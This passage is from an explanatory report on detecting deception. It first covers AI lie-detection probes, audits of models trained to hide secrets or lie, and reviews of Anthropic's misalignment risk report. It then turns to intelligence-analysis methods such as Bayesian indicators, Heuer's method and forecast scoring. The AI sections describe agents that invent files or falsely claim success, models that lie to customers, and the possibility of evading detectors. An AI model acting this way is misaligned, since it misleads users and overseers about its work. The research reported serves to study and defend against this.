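They then tested the detectors on the models they had trained to lie. The table gives the median *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements correctly identified as honest. Guessing would score 0.50.

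| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detector that read the written reasoning did best on the trained liars, scoring 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had chosen conversations in which the reasoning revealed the belief, so their test favoured this detector. The detector might have done much worse on a model that lied without writing about it.

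Training was only part of the reason for the falls in performance. When the researchers used prompts instead of training to produce the gender secret, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still performed close to chance. Those two detectors apparently don't detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably caused its decline.

If the Did-You-Lie probe makes mistakes equally often on lies and honest statements, and an auditor initially thinks a statement is as likely to be a lie as not, an alarm raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 65%. Cooney and colleagues want a detector that can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal" with at least 95% confidence. The best probe on GLM 5.1, one of the stronger models, reached only 0.91 even when the model was prompted to lie. They conclude such detectors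 may be useful alongside other auditing tools but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Detector scores can also depend on small technical choices. In an earlier test, the Apollo probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's alarm threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73%.

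### Whether the results carry over to unplanned traits

Developers worry most about traits that nobody meant to create, and these could be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which narrow training changed a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a trait that developed gradually might be spread more widely. The auditor in their study also knew there was something to find.

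In other ways, the planted secrets may be harder to find than unplanned habits. The researchers trained their models not to confess, while an unplanned habit may show in ordinary conversation, as flattery did in AuditBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a weak auditor by late-2026 standards, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same tools.

Similar doubts apply to the lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues prompted models to lie, then trained them to behave the same way without the prompt. Real lying could arise at any stage of training and might look different inside the model. They also did not train any model specifically to evade the detectors, so a model that tried to evade them could succeed more often than these test models did.

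Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied deception that nobody had planted or requested. They gave an agent built on Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete properly, for example because a file was missing or a tool was broken. In some runs the agent reported the problem, and in others it invented a file or claimed success. The researchers trained a detector on activations from before the step that revealed whether the agent would report the problem or deceive.

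Given one honest and one deceptive run, the detector scored the deceptive run higher about 89% of the time. It did as well with activations from seven steps earlier. At the start of a task it did no better than chance, so the signal seems to develop as the agent works. The researchers also steered activations towards honesty in runs that were heading for deception, and 56% of those runs ended honestly.

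This is good evidence that some unplanned deception leaves internal traces before it appears in words. But the detector was trained on 1,500 labelled runs of the same five kinds of task, and a developer looking for an unknown trait has no such examples. The labels also describe what the agent did rather than what it believed, so the detector may have been responding to a readiness to guess when information was missing. That is worth catching, but it differs from an intention to mislead.

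Failure on planted secrets is therefore more informative than success. If a detector can't catch models built to lie, there is no reason to rely on it elsewhere. But a detector that does catch them may only be picking up side effects of the way researchers build such models.

### What internal readings add to words

Training that rewards a model's answers shapes its words directly and its activations only indirectly, so a contradiction between the two can be informative. If a shop's AI agent tells a customer that she is owed nothing while its activations indicate that she is entitled to a refund, it is less likely that the agent answered out of ignorance.

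KnownLieBench looked for this contradiction in two models, using 16 invented cases and a method that translates activations into likely words. In Qwen3.5-27B, the method could distinguish entitled customers from others before the model answered. But in both models, the signal for "entitled" was weaker when the model answered deceptively than when it answered honestly, so someone who checked only at the moment of the answer might miss it. The paper cautions that the signal doesn't directly measure belief.

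Reading a model's internals matters more as models write down less of their reasoning. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, had shifted towards present-day safety, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team now works on detecting misconduct that a model doesn't put into words and on explaining incidents in which models misbehaved. Explaining an incident often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

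Researchers still have to interpret the readings, and can get them wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model's features got different results. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to text unrelated to religion, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection. Researchers can check an interpretation against cases where they know the truth, but for lies they again face the problem of labelling. Activations could also become less informative if developers trained models against the readings, as happened to written reasoning in Google's accidental run.

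Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more practical than fully explaining its mechanisms. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

For now, internal readings work best as a guide to what to ask. One AuditBench habit was scepticism about AI regulation. When the auditor could only chat with one model that had this habit, it found the scepticism in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, the number rose to 8. The auditor used these features to choose its questions, and the model's answers then revealed the scepticism. With assisted prefilling, which needs no access to activations, the auditor found it in 15 of 16 audits.

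### An outside judgement of the combined evidence

A developer that has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use can't wait for a perfect detector, so it combines several kinds of imperfect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for *misalignment*, which means having aims or habits that conflict with what the developers intended. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both undetected and present across many situations. Its evidence comes from experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It argues separately that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that the models may be aware of being tested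 more often than it believes.

The report rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

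They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments without altering its conclusions.

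METR's reassurance is therefore based mostly on what the models could not yet do, which testers can estimate without knowing the models' aims. It will weaken as models become more capable, unless methods for inferring their aims also improve.

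## Combining indicators and stating a probability

Analysts judging an AI model's risk or a government's plans usually have several weak indicators rather than one strong one. They can combine these under Bayes' rule by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but this greatly overstates the strength of the evidence if the indicators repeat the same information.

### Three indicators or one

Suppose that in April German announcers stop giving dates, newspapers stop printing soldiers' letters from the front, and newsreels stop showing tanks. Each change is three times as probable if the government plans to attack as if it does not. The analyst starts with a 10% probability that it plans to attack, or odds of 1 to 9. If the changes are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. The new odds are 27 to 9, a probability of 75%.

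But the propaganda ministry may have sent radio stations, newspapers and film studios a single directive to say less about the front. They would all obey it whatever the reason, so once the analyst has noticed the missing dates, the missing letters and tanks add no evidence. In that case the probability is 25%, the same as for the missing dates alone.

Many cases fall in between. The analyst can then take the indicators in turn and ask how much each one adds to those before it:

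combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B given A × ratio for C given A and B

If newspapers follow the radio into silence in 80% of cases with a plan and 60% of cases without one, their silence has a likelihood ratio of only 80/60, or 1.33. The radio and newspaper silences together have a ratio of 4, which raises the probability of a plan to 31%.

An analyst can check whether indicators share a cause by asking whose decisions each one required. Changes that begin on the same day or use the same phrases suggest a common instruction. Past records can also reveal a connection. If radio dropped dates in 20% of the weeks when there was no plan, and newspapers dropped letters in 20% of them, the two should have coincided in about 4% of those weeks by chance. If they coincided in 15%, something connects them. The analyst has to examine weeks with and without a plan separately, because a plan that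 causes both changes will make them coincide even if nothing else connects them.

Indicators may also have a common cause on the analyst's side. If one translator worked on all the broadcasts, a single misunderstood word can produce several indicators.

### Looking for a few lies among many statements

Suppose a security office has 1,000 statements, of which 50 are lies. It uses a test that correctly identifies 70% of lies and 70% of truths, roughly what the better verbal methods achieve in the laboratory.

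| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Truths | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 320 flags, or about 11%, are correct. If half of the statements had been lies, as in most laboratory studies, 350 of 500 flags would have been correct. The test has the same error rates in both settings, but honest statements are so common in the office that even a modest error rate produces far more false alarms than real detections.

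The office therefore can't accuse anyone based on a flag alone. The test is still useful if the office has a slower but better check, such as comparing a statement with card records. It can then check 320 statements instead of 1,000 and still find 70% of the lies. But the test misses 15 lies, so it is unsuitable if missing even one would be disastrous.

A second verbal test with the same accuracy would raise the share of flags that are correct to 22% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The mistakes probably would be related, because an honest witness who says little is likely to fail both tests.

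### Writing down what each explanation predicts

People also tend to find what they expect. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), CIA veteran Richards Heuer describes how analysts usually pick the explanation they already suspect, see that the evidence fits it, and stop. They don't notice that most of the same evidence fits other explanations too. Heuer proposes a remedy in the same chapter, "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses", which is named after the method.

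In Heuer's method, the analyst lists every reasonable explanation and all the significant evidence, including assumptions and things that should have happened but didn't. The analyst then makes a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence. Working across each row, the analyst judges how well the item fits each explanation and removes items that don't help to tell the explanations apart. A fever, for instance, shows that a patient is ill but seldom shows which illness. The analyst then works down the columns, trying to disprove each explanation, and rechecks the few items that decide the result. The final report gives the likelihood of every explanation and names future events that would suggest the judgement is wrong.

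In an invented example, Heuer considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement of his intentions has no value as evidence, because he might announce either course and take the other.

The cells can contain pluses and minuses, or the probability of seeing each item if the explanation is true. Here is an invented table for April:

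| | Secret plan to attack | Attack given up | No decision, but a new department head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Every station drops dates on the same day | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| The government promises to stay on the defensive | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The army cancels soldiers' leave | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Final probability | 38% | 55% | 7% |

To get the last row, the analyst multiplies the figures in each column, then divides each product by the sum of the three products. This assumes the items are independent under each explanation. The government's promise doesn't change the probabilities. The cancelled leave matters most, so the analyst should recheck that report first. Without it, the probability of a secret attack would be only 15%.

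Heuer suggests that the explanation with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. In this table that is the secret attack, because none of the evidence fits it badly. But it is more probable that the leaders have given up the attack, because that explanation was five times as likely to begin with. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that the method can depart from Bayes' rule in this way when the starting probabilities are far from equal. Heuer calls the count a rough ranking and leaves the decision to the analyst.

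### Whether the method helps

A 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind, although researchers had hardly tested them. A later experiment tested Heuer's method with 50 British intelligence analysts. They read how common 12 traits were in each of four tribes and which traits a detained man had, then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Half had just completed a course in the method and used it, while the other half worked as they liked.

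The four probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 177% among analysts who used the method and 154% among the others. The average error was 26 percentage points with the method and 21 without it, although neither difference was statistically significant. Analysts who used the method were much better at recognising which traits were informative, but those who recognised them best were not noticeably more accurate.

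The two groups may have differed less than the experimenters intended. Dhami and colleagues found that 80% of the analysts who were free to choose their method drew up a similar table, and that most of the analysts told to count only evidence against each explanation did not do so. The experimenters also told everyone to assume the man's answers were true, so the result is weak evidence about deceptive sources.

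*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) made the task more realistic by using evidence of varying reliability. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect. Students who had learnt analysis of competing hypotheses and students who had only read about biases both preferred questions that might clear him, and the two groups gave similar ratings of his guilt. Six experiments, including these, found little or no overall benefit from the method and some sign of harm, though parts of it may help.

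Correcting the arithmetic in their estimates helped the British analysts more. If someone gives four exclusive possibilities 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and subtracting 5 points from each brings it to 100%. Such corrections cut the analysts' average error by 35%. Averaging all 50 corrected answers brought the reduction to 61%, and most of the gain from averaging came with the first few people. But averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

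Listing rival explanations still seems worthwhile, since an analyst can't assign a probability to an explanation nobody has thought of. The case for ranking them by their minuses is much weaker.

### Deception has to predict something

Heuer advises analysts not to dismiss deception until they have searched for it systematically, because a good deception leaves few signs. The opposite mistake is to treat convincing evidence as skilful deception and unconvincing evidence as clumsy deception, so that nothing can count against the suspicion of deception.

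Heuer's *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987) describes how CIA officers made this mistake. Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer, offered to work for the CIA in 1962 and defected in 1964. Some CIA officers believed the KGB had sent him to protect a Soviet agent high in the CIA. They confined him, interrogated him as an enemy and wrote an 835-page report on the gaps and contradictions in his story.

Many of these anomalies had the same few causes. Nosenko lied to hide failures in his career and to seem more important. Transcripts of his first meetings contained serious errors. The interrogators also took his job title, *zamestitel*, to mean "deputy", when "assistant" would have been closer, so he seemed ignorant of things a deputy should know. A hundred anomalies with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would together multiply the odds by almost 14,000 if they were independent, but would change them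 very little if they all came from one mistranslation and a few embarrassing secrets.

Officers then suspected other sources who supported Nosenko's account, until the supposed plot included about a dozen people. These cases did not confirm one another, because they all depended on the same premise. Even the theory's main supporters may not have reached it independently. *The Monster Plot* (2011), an article in the CIA's journal, notes that the KGB defector Anatoliy Golitsyn's analysis agreed completely with the theories of James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief. Heuer thinks Golitsyn may have got part of his theory from talking to Angleton.

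A hypothesis can't gain support from every possible outcome, because the probabilities of the outcomes under that hypothesis must add up to 100%. If a confession would have been evidence that Nosenko was a plant, his failure to confess was evidence that he wasn't. Suppose 70% of plants would confess under such pressure, and 5% of genuine defectors would confess falsely. The lack of a confession has a likelihood ratio of 30/95, or about 0.32, and lowers a 50% probability that he was a plant to 24%.

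Nosenko admitted only to self-serving lies. The theory also implied that investigators would find the Soviet agent in the CIA and that Nosenko's leads would come to nothing. Investigators found no such agent, and a significant number of his leads exposed valuable KGB agents. His information led the State Department to 52 hidden microphones in its Moscow embassy, 47 of them still working. Heuer had believed there was a plot, but began to doubt it as the theory's predictions failed.

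He still thought it would have been irresponsible not to consider the theory. The mistake was to defend it instead of testing it, and this did harm. The CIA's history of the affair concludes that "mirror reading", the technique officers used to interpret suspected deception, impeded the development of new sources. The CIA also wrongly suspected Yuriy Loginov, who was sent back to the Soviet Union against his will in a 1969 prisoner exchange and may have been executed.

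An analyst who suspects that the missing dates are a bluff should therefore write down what evidence a bluff would produce before looking for it. For example, the analyst might expect rumours of an attack to reach neutral embassies but no extra fuel to reach the front. If fuel arrives and the embassies hear nothing, a bluff becomes less probable.

### Putting a probability into words

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the estimating board what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged between 20-80 and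 80-20, although they had all agreed to the same phrase.

Kent and a colleague proposed fixed meanings:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to use it without adjectives such as "serious". Some colleagues objected that this gave language a false precision. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. The CIA wrote in a later introduction to Kent's essay that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

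A number removes the ambiguity about odds but can still depend on an unstated assumption. In the April example, the same three changes give 75% if they are independent and 25% if they follow from one directive. An analyst who, after considering the evidence, is 80% sure there was a directive should report 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 75%, or 35%. The report should also give the 25% and 75% figures, because a reader may know something about the directive that the analyst doesn't.

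### Scoring forecasts

The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of numerical forecasts. For each forecast, the scorer takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the same three changes appear in four different springs, and an attack follows in one. An analyst who said 25% every time has an average score of

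(0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875

An analyst who treated the changes as independent and said 75% every time would score 0.4375. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so counting the same evidence three times gives a worse score than ignoring it.

The score is *strictly proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions* used it to assess scientists' predictions of whether their papers would be accepted, and found the scientists overconfident on average.

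Forecasts are well *calibrated* if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If a dangerous event happens in one spring out of four, an analyst who gives it a 25% probability every spring is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which springs are riskier.

Intelligence analysts seem to be too cautious when they state probabilities. In 2014, Mandel and Barnes found that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, as they would be if events called 75% likely happened 90% of the time. Moving the forecasts closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the bias. Researchers could check those forecasts, so analysts may not be as cautious about hidden motives. The same adjustment would make a forecast worse if the analyst had already counted one directive as three separate pieces of evidence.

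From 2011 to 2015 the American intelligence community ran forecasting competitions on questions such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that five university groups competed for the best Brier score and that several strategies improved people's forecasts. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend using such methods alongside techniques like Heuer's, not in place of them. Since Heuer's method has done poorly in experiments, an agency that combines the two should score forecasts made with and without his method.

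### When the truth comes late, in part or never

The CIA was still investigating Nosenko 17 years after he defected. Analysts can get some feedback sooner by forecasting an event that depends on the hidden state. Suppose a government that has planned an attack has an 80% chance of attacking by the end of August, and a government that has not has a 5% chance. An analyst who thinks there is a 25% chance of a plan should forecast an attack with a probability of 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 5, or about 24%. If August ends without an attack, the probability that there was a plan falls to about 7%. It stays above zero because leaders sometimes cancel plans.

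When the truth is known for only some statements, it matters how those statements were chosen. A security office that investigates only flagged statements will never learn how many lies its test misses, so it should also investigate a random sample of the others. In the earlier example, a sample of 100 of the 680 unflagged statements would contain about two lies. The resulting estimate would be rough, but better than assuming the test missed none.

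Some questions have no answer yet. Kent notes that a foreign government may not have decided what to do, in which case even its leaders don't know. Other questions, such as how frightened a speaker was, may never be answered. The analyst can still test the method on similar cases with known answers, and ask a colleague to judge the same evidence without seeing the first judgement. Neither step verifies the judgement, because the new case may differ from the old ones and both analysts may share a mistaken assumption.

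Analysts should still write down each probability with its date, evidence and assumptions, because records that can be used to check it sometimes turn up unexpectedly. George could check the wartime inferences against Goebbels' diary because the analysts had written them down before anyone knew what the diary contained.
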